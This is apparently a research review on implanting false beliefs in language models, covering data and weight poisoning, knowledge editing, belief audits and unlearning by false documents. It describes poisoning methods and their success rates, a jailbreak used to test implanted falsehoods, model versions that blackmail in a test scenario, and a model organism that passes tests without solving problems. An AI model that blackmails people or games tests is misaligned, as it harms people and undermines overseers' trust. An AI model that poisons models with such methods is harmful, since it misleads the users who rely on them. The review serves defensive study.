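A later study measures a belief's stability by how well it fits with the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although its probability is the same. They define the stability of a belief P as

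γ(P) = (number of statements x for which p(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x is any other statement that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements it believes. If a belief's probability stays above t given each of 880 out of 1,000 such statements, its stability is 0.88. The researchers estimated p(P | x) by applying a probe to the model's internal activity as it processed sentences of the form "Given x, P".

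Across 12 models, a belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Statements that were unusually stable or unstable for their probability in one model also tended to be so in others, though these correlations were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31 for the typical pair of models. This is some evidence that beliefs with equal priors can differ in stability, but shared quirks in the statements or the probe could also produce this agreement.

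Dies and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities and challenging the model about each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the difference was typically only 0.01 to 0.03 in probability, and its confidence interval included zero in 24 of the combinations. Movement in either direction counted, so a model that became surer of its answer after a challenge was scored as less resistant.

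In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. The word definitions included many ambiguous relationships, which might explain why they were less stable than city locations. But the statements about medicines were at least as unstable, and they are difficult mainly because they require specialised knowledge. The scores also depend on which other statements the researchers included for each subject. As in the earlier study, the researchers did not train any model further.

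### Editing narrow and broad categories

Experiments that change a model's weights have mostly used categories nobody disputes. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) compared narrow changes, such as making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, with broad ones, such as making a cat a kind of plant. They built 99 such pairs and edited three older models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Besides fine-tuning and LoRA, they used ROME, which directly rewrites weights in the layers that store facts, and MEMIT, a related method that makes many edits at once.

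Ge and colleagues call a new claim perplexing when the model gives it a low probability before the edit. The broad claims were more perplexing in all three models, and they conclude that broader categories are harder to edit. Their results support that conclusion in only three of the 12 combinations of model and method, all with ROME or MEMIT.

Fine-tuning and LoRA show no such difficulty with broad edits. Their p-values for the comparison with narrow edits are between 0.77 and 0.99. The test apparently checked only whether broad edits worked less well. If so, values this close to 1 suggest that broad edits worked slightly better. Breadth therefore seems to hinder particular editing methods rather than training in general.

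The new claim's probability was a better predictor of success. In a separate set of 2,000 facts, claims that were less probable before editing were also less probable afterward, in every combination of model and method. The correlations for fine-tuning were between 0.16 and 0.48. The original fact's probability was not significantly related to success. This agrees with the results of Slocum and colleagues and has the same limitation, because it concerns final levels rather than changes. Ge and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may also affect how perplexing a claim is, but they didn't test this.

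One of the twelve facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues replaced with falsehoods through fine-tuning was about Pluto, presumably its status as a planet. The original model clearly represented the true version as true, so a public dispute doesn't necessarily leave a model unsure. After training, Pluto was the only exception to their main pattern, because the model gave more misaligned answers than expected from its remaining belief in the truth. This is weak evidence, because it is a single unexplained exception and the experiment measured misalignment, not how easily the belief changed.

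### What changes along with the category

Changing something's category can change dozens of other beliefs about it, because people and models use categories to infer properties. If a cobra were a kind of dog, we would expect it to bark and have four legs. These inferences are examples of the warranted spread discussed earlier.

When a category is disputed, a model can reclassify an object by changing either its beliefs about the object or its definition of the category. If it keeps the IAU's definition and learns that Pluto is a planet, it should infer that Pluto has cleared its orbit. If it adopts the rival definition, its beliefs about Pluto's orbit should stay the same, but it should also classify Eris, Ceres and the Moon as planets. Training documents that only call Pluto a planet don't determine which change the model should make.

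Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, tested whether editing a model to put something in a new category also changes the properties the model attributes to it. They made 976 edits to Llama 2 7B, each assigning a familiar animal, plant, food, drink, vehicle or instrument to a new category. The edits mentioned only the category. Multiple-choice questions then covered properties that should have changed and properties that the old and new categories share. For comparison, they prompted the model to imagine the change of category, and gave 19 people the same instruction.

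| Correct answers | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost always taught the model the new category, but the model did no better than guessing on questions about the changed properties. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 23%, while guessing would score about 25%. The model might have inferred a few of the new properties, or training might have disrupted the old ones, since a model that had forgotten them would have to guess.

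These edits taught the model a bare statement, so they probably understate what training on varied documents, as in SDF, can do.

Powell and colleagues also report that edits work better on less typical members of a category, such as a Pekingese rather than a Labrador, but fine-tuning improved accuracy by almost the same amount for both. The share of changed properties the model got right rose from 15% to 25% for less typical members and from 13% to 22% for typical ones.

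Researchers have also tried changing the definition of a category instead of one of its members. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out this task. For example, one might redefine "publisher" and then check whether the model still considers Victoria University Press a publisher. When *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) applied ROME to such definitions in Llama 2 7B, the edits worked less well than edits to ordinary facts. Even when the definition changed, the model usually still treated the old members as members. Similarly, an edited model might define a planet as any round object too light for fusion but still list only eight planets.

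## Which facts are most exposed to deliberate tampering?

Obscure facts with a plausible false alternative are probably the most exposed. In the clearest comparison so far, corrupting an obscure fact took about 40% fewer false examples than corrupting a famous one. Fewer people ask about obscure facts, so errors in them may also last longer. But 40% is a modest difference, and standard benchmarks can miss a changed fact of either kind.

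### Who can alter a model's beliefs

| Who | What they control | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants text on the web | What the text says and where it appears | Whether it reaches the training data, and all later training |
| A supplier of fine-tuning data | The wording and number of false examples | The training settings and the rest of the data |
| A distributor of altered open weights | Every parameter, with time to test the result before release | What users check or train afterwards |

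Most planted web text never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that text posted in public comment sections would do so. It found such sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and an open developer's quality filters then kept 5.5% of the pages containing them. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one open training set, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach it. The estimate also leaves out defences against automated posting that don't show up in a page's code.

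Graf and colleagues then pre-trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. Ordinary instruction tuning cut the gap from 19 points to less than 3.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), found a more lasting effect. The researchers pre-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with the same share of false text. After instruction tuning and further training on human preferences, the models still leaned towards planted errors, such as California being larger than Texas. The two studies used different data for this later training, which may explain the disagreement.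 Both report averages over many comparisons, so they don't show which facts were easiest to change.

People who supply fine-tuning data can tamper with a model more directly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that attackers could use poisoned examples to manipulate both open and proprietary models in tasks on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

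Someone who distributes a model can tamper with it without training data by editing its weights directly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical claims by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. Across 1,025 claims, the false completion became much more probable and the true one less so, even when they reworded the prompt. But when they edited false statements linked to medical licensing questions into Llama 3 8B, only 36% of its answers changed.

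### Are obscure facts easier to change?

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, paired ten famous topics with ten obscure ones from the same fields, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They changed one detail throughout true texts about each topic, such as the year a company was founded, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the altered texts. After 200 false examples, the error rate on the changed detail had risen by 53.6 percentage points for obscure topics and 34.9 for famous ones. Obscure topics remained more vulnerable when the false examples made up only 1 or 2% of the training data.

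If changing a model's belief about an obscure fact takes 40% fewer fine-tuning examples than changing its belief about a famous one, the famous fact takes about 1.7 times as many. Anyone who can generate text automatically can produce the extra examples with little difficulty.

The study measured fame by web searches and Wikipedia page views, not by the probability the model gave each fact. A famous subject can have little-known details, such as the year Nvidia was founded. The error rate counts every wrong answer, whether or not it matches the planted one. Peng and colleagues compared this rate with the rate before fine-tuning, not with the rate for a model trained on true versions of the same texts. Some of the extra errors on obscure topics could therefore be the ordinary forgetting described earlier.

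Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores frequently repeated facts in several places, so damage to one copy leaves the others intact. As evidence, they found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more vulnerable than those with 70 or 72 billion, and compressed models more vulnerable than the originals. But larger models may have learned more about obscure topics, which would produce the same pattern.

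Enough training does change a model's beliefs about famous facts. In an experiment described below, eight models came to prefer false capitals for countries such as France in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. For the smaller models, the false statements made up about 35% of the training text, far more than someone posting on the web could expect to contribute.

The evidence supports a moderate link between how obscure a subject is and how easily fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs about it, but it comes mainly from one study of twenty topics. The earlier results on plausibility suggest that auditors should also consider how plausible the false answer is. Moving a founding date by three years may be easy even for a famous company, while a claim that contradicts basic physics may be hard to implant even if few people discuss the subject.

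### Are obscure facts less likely to be checked?

Benchmarks are a poor way to find a single altered fact, famous or not. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller Llama model on 200 false examples about famous topics, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.3 to 67.6. Han and colleagues found no change in how well their altered models predicted ordinary text.

Medical misinformation in training data can be just as hard to detect from benchmark scores. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025) in which misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

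Famous facts have some protection because more people are likely to ask about them and recognise a wrong answer. Changing them also seems to cause more errors on related topics. When Peng and colleagues raised the error rate for Nvidia by about 42 points, the rate for its competitor AMD rose by about 15. For obscure topics, a 65-point rise increased the error rate on related topics by less than 7.5 points. It is reasonable to infer that errors about obscure facts last longer, but none of these studies measured how long a changed fact went unnoticed.

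Attackers also choose facts for what they could gain. Han and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants a model to recommend its product. A false maximum dose for a rarely prescribed drug could do more harm than a false capital of France, and fewer users would spot it. Auditors should therefore consider the consequences of an error as well as how easily someone could cause it.

### False claims with warnings attached

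Labelling false text as false doesn't reliably stop a model from believing it after training on it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents that treated each claim as true, then stated in several sentences before and after the text that the claim was false. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on these documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

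| Training documents | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, belief in the claims was only 15.3%. The model could understand the warnings, but fine-tuning taught it the claims anyway. Adding reminders around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. Labelling the claims as fiction also failed in a smaller model, where belief rose above 97%.

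With warnings alone, belief was within four points of its level without them, so plausibility had little room to change the effect. When the documents also gave the true version of events, the more plausible claims kept the most belief. This matches Slocum and colleagues' finding that warnings weakened only blatantly false claims, but with six claims it is hard to say how strong the relationship is.

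The wording of the denial mattered a great deal. When new documents denied the claim in the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. Slocum and colleagues found that training also stopped implanting a claim effectively when they told the model to pretend that the documents were true. That instruction described the false world, so the model may have been able to predict the documents from the prompt without storing the claim.

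Mayne and colleagues also found that a model could learn to treat a claim as false while training on documents with warnings, as long as they added example answers that didn't support the claim. When they removed those examples and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned, and it rose most for the most plausible claims. A model that gives the right answer after a repair may therefore start believing the claim again if the original documents remain in its training data.

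### Right answers and wrong decisions

Most poisoning studies ask the model directly about the altered fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested decisions that depend on it. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matching models on the true versions. The models then played a game in which they answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule could correct any single wrong answer, and the training data never mentioned the game.

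The table shows four of the eight models, including those with the largest and smallest effects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in game, true training | False capital picked in game, false training | Game accuracy, true training | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
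| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Direct questions made the falsehood seem more thoroughly learned than it was. Similarly, models in the earlier experiments learned a new category but not its implications. The training statements used only a few sentence templates, and more varied documents might have had a larger effect on decisions.

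Direct questions could also miss damage if the test records only which answer is ahead. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average lead in those cases had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those 15 cases also accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Two models with truthful training differed in this way in only about three games.

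#### Checking a repair

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to correct a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned false capitals in place of true ones. After training on the true statements, the model passed the usual test, preferring the right capital in 96 to 100% of comparisons. But its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same training.

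The correction seems to have caused this failure by damaging the models' ability to use the facts, but only in models previously trained on falsehoods. The falsehoods themselves were not the immediate cause. Before the correction, the poisoned models scored between 81 and 94% in the game. Afterwards, the rule picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and the models' yes-or-no answers were close to random.

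Anyone checking a repair therefore needs to test the model's decisions before and after it, and ideally apply the same correction to a clean model. Without the test before the repair, the failure would look like leftover misinformation.

This collapse may not be common. It occurred in all three runs, but they all used the same small model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction restored the facts and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, the clean models also lost accuracy, so the loss can't be attributed specifically to false training. Correction is still needed, because replaying clean text that didn't mention the altered facts left the false answers in place.

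#### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

After training on the posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

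The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to see which part of the posts taught the story. Texts that gave the correct number but called the charges "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58% of answers, while texts with the inflated number and the correct legal wording never produced it. An audit of a complex claim should therefore check each part of it.

### Defences and their limits

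#### Screening the data

Existing filters mostly check whether a document is well written, not whether it is true. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments were not significantly less likely to pass than pages with genuine ones. Some developers have a model rewrite training text, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting. Peng and colleagues' documents would be especially hard to catch because each differs from a true one in a single detail.

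Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and checking successive copies of a page for new comments. These measures would discard some useful text, and they wouldn't stop people from publishing falsehoods on their own sites. Results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that removing a false document, or rewriting it so that each sentence denies the claim, is safer than attaching a warning.

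Developers can also screen what a model writes. Alber and colleagues checked medical output against a database of known relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages, though about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. Such a database can only check claims it covers, and it probably covers obscure ones least well.

#### Comparing log-odds before and after an update

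An auditor with copies of a model from before and after an update can measure how far each fact's log-odds moved, even if no answer changed. This would have detected the facts about capitals that were weakened but still passed the direct test. If the auditor compares the true answer with all other answers combined, they don't need to guess which falsehood an attacker chose.

Ordinary training also shifts log-odds, so the auditor needs to know how large a shift is normal. Training a second model on trusted data can show this, but it is expensive. If the auditor checks 100,000 facts and 1% of the unaltered ones exceed the threshold by chance, the auditor will also have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms.

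The comparison also needs a trustworthy earlier copy. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders who have a model's weights but no training data and no trusted model to compare it with. Its benchmark covers hidden triggers, not false facts, but someone who downloads altered weights from an unknown source is in the same position. If a trusted copy exists, comparing the two models' activations, as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, might reveal which subject to investigate, though mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens that signal.

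#### Choosing audit questions by prior

Suppose an auditor can check 1,000 of 100,000 facts, and someone has altered one of them. A random sample has a 1% chance of including the altered fact. If the model holds 10,000 of the facts weakly, and there is an even chance that the altered fact is among them, checking only facts from that group raises the chance to 5%. The auditor would still miss the altered fact 95% of the time. An attacker who expects this strategy could avoid detection entirely by altering a firmly held fact, so some of the checks should remain random.

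Auditors need priors from before the suspected tampering, because an altered model may be very confident in its new falsehood, which would make that fact seem safe. An auditor without an earlier copy could estimate priors from a different model, but the two models may be uncertain about different facts.

Probes could help find suspicious facts, but they can misclassify simple sentences. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines truth probes in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Probes trained on simple statements tended to rate false negated statements as true and true ones as false. They seemed to detect whether a city and a country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Auditors should therefore test a probe on negated statements before relying on it.

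#### Testing decisions

Testing a model's decisions can reveal problems that direct questions miss, but each test takes more work to design and score. A model can also fail without having been tampered with. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, Llama and Gemma models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but still failed most of the decisions. To attribute a failure to false training, the auditor needs a comparison model trained in the same way on true text, which usually only the developer could produce.

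## Can defenders choose beliefs that will hold once implanted?

Developers can often get a model to repeat and defend a false claim if it is plausible and few other facts depend on it. They have less control over whether the claim survives further training, or over what else changes in the model. The knowledge they most want to replace may also be the hardest to change. In one large experiment, adding false scientific documents to the training data gave no clear benefit over removing the true ones.

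### Why developers implant beliefs

One reason for defenders to implant false beliefs is to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. This is a form of unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. An attacker who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but a convincing wrong answer may waste the attacker's time.

Researchers also implant beliefs to build "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw, used to test methods of finding flaws. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds, including one that writes code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. These implanted beliefs need to last only as long as the experiment.

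The same method can strengthen beliefs that developers want a model to keep. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on synthetic documents that reflect their constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants them to have. Some researchers also hope that controlling a model's beliefs could make the model easier to oversee.

### A detail about concrete and a law of physics

Plausible falsehoods are the easiest to implant, but most false claims about a subject will be implausible to a model with strong knowledge of it. Two earlier examples, the claims that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, show how much plausibility matters.

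Suppose a language model initially gives the concrete claim a probability of 0.2 against the true account, and the gravity claim 0.0001. In the simple model of gradient descent, the concrete claim needs 2.1 units of training to reach even odds and 12.3 to reach a probability of 0.9. The gravity claim needs 10.2 units and 20.4 units. By this estimate, a developer who trained for long enough could implant either claim, and the gravity claim would take less than twice as much training to reach 0.9.

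The simple model leaves out the other beliefs that depend on each claim. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. If gravity stayed the same at the Earth's surface but fell with the cube of distance, the Earth's pull on the Moon would be 60 times weaker. At the same distance, the Moon's orbit would take √60 (about 7.7) times as long, or roughly seven months instead of 27 days. A language model that has learned the length of the Moon's orbit can find the contradiction with one short calculation. To prevent this, the developer would also have to change the model's beliefs about the Moon, the tides and satellites, all of which have extensive support in the training data.

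Few other facts depend on how Roman concrete repairs itself, and noticing the error requires some knowledge of chemistry. A developer therefore has much less to rewrite.

Some dangerous knowledge may be more like the concrete example than the gravity one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. But a false version has to be wrong enough to be useless to an attacker, which limits how plausible it can be. It would also offer little protection if an expert could easily correct the error.

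### Replacing dangerous knowledge

Wang and colleagues taught a model false instructions on four dangerous topics. It still refused direct requests for help. They then used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) containing 400 examples. The fine-tuned model complied, but almost always gave the false instructions. Fine-tuning had barely changed its general abilities.

The model produced the false instructions for a Molotov cocktail even though they implausibly called for orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves. Plausibility may still matter, because the test recorded only what the model wrote when asked. An attacker who noticed the orange juice could tell the model to look for mistakes, and implausible claims tend to fail under that kind of challenge. Wang and colleagues also point out that users might compare several answers, and that a model with tools might still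 be able to help them.

A second type of jailbreak, an automatically optimised string of text, worked on the fine-tuned models but not on the original model. This suggests that the training had weakened the fine-tuned models' refusals, although they still gave only false instructions.

#### False documents compared with filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tested false documents on a larger scale, as part of training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their main defence was to filter out text on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

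Multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics tested what the models had learned. The test excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model answered 44% correctly and a model with a slightly looser filter answered 34%, while guessing would score 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the filtered one 44.7%.

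The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 biology documents in two ways to test whether false knowledge would protect a model better than ignorance. One version changed technical terms and numbers in ways a non-expert would not notice. The other was close to nonsense, with constant references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

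The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of real text about the subject. Filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps. Adding the false documents slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions. It didn't help on the other tests, and it often raised the models' scores on the knowledge the documents were supposed to suppress.

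O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess answers from superficial clues. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scores 46% on the full set of questions. They also suspect that the falsehoods were not coherent, because Claude rewrote each document separately. Claude was told to swap names and sometimes invent words, so two documents about the same organism could easily contradict each other. Slocum and colleagues instead based all the documents for each claim on one detailed description of a false world.

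The experiment therefore doesn't show that a coherent set of false documents would fail. It also provides little evidence about overwriting established knowledge, because filtering had already removed most of what the false claims would have had to replace. The questions tested only for true answers, so they didn't measure whether the models believed the false claims.

#### Does the original knowledge remain?

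A model may still store the true answer after it has learned to give a false one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge but recovered most of it after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. It reports the conclusion that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid this protection but had no effect on the filtered models. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a prompt together.

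Even filtering might only delay a determined attacker. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and running more would be cheap. The researchers think finding enough suitable text would be harder.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test of implanted falsehoods than asking the model questions. They suggest fine-tuning the model to distinguish its true beliefs from the implanted ones. A researcher could implant 100 falsehoods, train the model to identify 50 of them, and see whether it also recognises the other 50. If it does, it has probably kept some record of which claims are false. The harder probe that Slocum and colleagues used is similar, but it trains a separate classifier and leaves the model unchanged.

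### Strengthening true beliefs

Developers who strengthen a true belief don't have to overcome contradictory knowledge elsewhere in the model. Most of the recent work, however, is about values and conduct rather than ordinary facts.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, a description of how the models should behave. This training came after pre-training but before the fine-tuning that teaches good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. The beliefs a model acquires earlier can therefore affect what it learns from later training.

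Later training can also weaken those beliefs. Nutter and colleagues examined versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, some of which its developers had trained on documents about a constitution. The table shows how often the versions committed blackmail in a scenario that gave them the opportunity. The figures in the first row come from the team that trained the models.

| Stage of training | Without the documents | With the documents | Effect of the documents added afterwards |
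|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
| After instruction tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The last column shows a method that Nutter and colleagues call grafting:

new weights = finished model + (early model trained with the documents − early model trained without them)

Grafting restored the benefit that later training had mostly removed. The researchers didn't train the grafted model further, so this result doesn't show that the intended values had become more durable.

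Making a language model more confident in an ordinary fact would probably give limited protection on its own. In the simple model of gradient descent, lowering a false answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the training needed to raise it to 0.9 by only 28%, and an attacker could easily do that extra training. Training on true documents might protect a fact better if they also taught the model more of the fact's consequences, because an attacker would then have more to change. None of these experiments tested this.

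The penalty that Zhang and colleagues used to preserve well-connected facts during updates guards against accidental damage but not against attackers, who wouldn't apply it when training the model.

### Beliefs in untested situations

An implanted belief that passes a developer's tests may still fail in use. An agent that works for hours may read many sources that contradict the belief, and Wang and colleagues warn that the agent might gradually correct the error. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted mostly survived a short debate, but an agent might encounter much more opposition. Those claims were also isolated, and Slocum and colleagues expect that many safety uses may need larger systems of connected beliefs.

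Better tests would help, particularly ones a model can't pass by pretending. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, the forum critic who had a model pretend that honey spoils proposed using claims that are dangerous to act on. A reply to the post suggests choosing a claim that is harmless by itself but leads to dangerous advice when combined with something else. A developer might teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The training documents would contain nothing harmful, but a model that only pretended to believe the claim should still warn the user.

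### Could a capable model tell that it was misled?

Experiments so far haven't shown that more capable models are harder to deceive, even though they know more facts that could expose a falsehood. Wang and colleagues implanted their blatantly false claims in three Claude models of increasing capability and found about the same level of belief in each. In other model families, scores on the tests that compare true and false versions stayed level or rose with capability. As described earlier, Slocum and colleagues also found that larger models believed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

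These models date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Nutter and colleagues used the same kind of training to build a model organism from the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This shows that the method still works on a large recent model, but they tried only one behaviour and did not test a claim that contradicted firmly held knowledge.

Warning a model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false doesn't necessarily undo the belief. Slocum and colleagues gave their models this warning and told them to answer from common sense, but belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly overall. The warning didn't identify the false claim, so a model that accepted the warning would still have had to work out which of its beliefs to reject.

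Signs that a belief came from synthetic text might reveal that it was implanted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues' harder probe had to separate false implanted claims from true implanted ones. When they removed the true claims, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the training cutoff, presumably because it could then rely on signs of synthetic text. It missed false claims about events after the cutoff whether or not the true claims were included. Developers could make signs of synthetic text less useful for detection by implanting true claims in the same style as the false ones.

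### Harm to honest users

A developer who corrupts a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject also misleads people with good reasons to ask about it, such as safety officers and doctors. Filtering is less of a problem for them because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, a company could give trusted users access to a database of the missing information, which a filtered model can read. A model with implanted falsehoods would have to reconcile the database with its contrary beliefs.

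Implanting a belief can cause damage well beyond its subject. Besides unwanted priming and a weaker separation of true and false statements, Nutter and colleagues describe "reality drift", in which a model starts to treat invented people and things as real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55% after training on documents for model organisms.

Researchers suspect that training on synthetic documents disrupts what a finished model learned in its later stages of training. Grafting avoids some of this damage by training an early version of the model on the documents, then adding only the resulting weight changes to the finished model. For Harry Potter, grafting limited the probability to 25%.

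They also implanted five false claims from the previous section's study of warnings. To measure how consistent the model's preferences were, they had it choose between pairs of items and calculated the average of |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that it prefers one item to the other. The result is zero if the model is always indifferent and 0.8 if every P is 0.9. The table multiplies all scores by 100.

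| Qwen3-14B | Belief in false claims | General ability | Gap between real and invented things | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Training the finished model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly but avoided most of the damage. Ordinary training stopped at a similar level of belief still caused the damage (third row), so weaker belief doesn't explain the difference. Putting a tag at the start of each document also largely prevented reality drift in a model organism, but weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted.

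A developer who implants only true claims could still lower a model's general ability nearly as much as one who implants false claims. Tian and Rizoiu found that training Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals lowered its MMLU score by 4.4 points, while training it on true capitals lowered the score by 4.1. With texts about the spleen, the losses were 8.0 points for false claims and 7.8 for true ones. Model size may matter too, since in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* training changed more unrelated beliefs in the smaller of two models.

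Replacing well-established knowledge also risks the misalignment that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found in models that state a falsehood while still believing the truth. Ordinary screening would give developers little warning, because a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets. Making the false world coherent reduced the misalignment, so the coherence that helps a belief hold may also make the model safer.

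### Trust between developers and models

Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods. They recommend caution because it is an open question whether models have preferences that deserve moral consideration. They also worry that models that expect humans to alter their beliefs will be less trusting of what humans tell them.

This could matter if developers ever want to make a promise to a model, for example in return for its cooperation. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that being honest wouldn't be enough to make the promise credible. A developer with good enough tools for implanting beliefs could make a model believe that no such tools exist, so the model could not rely on its own belief that the developer is honest. The paper still concludes, reluctantly, that the benefits of the research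 outweigh this drawback.

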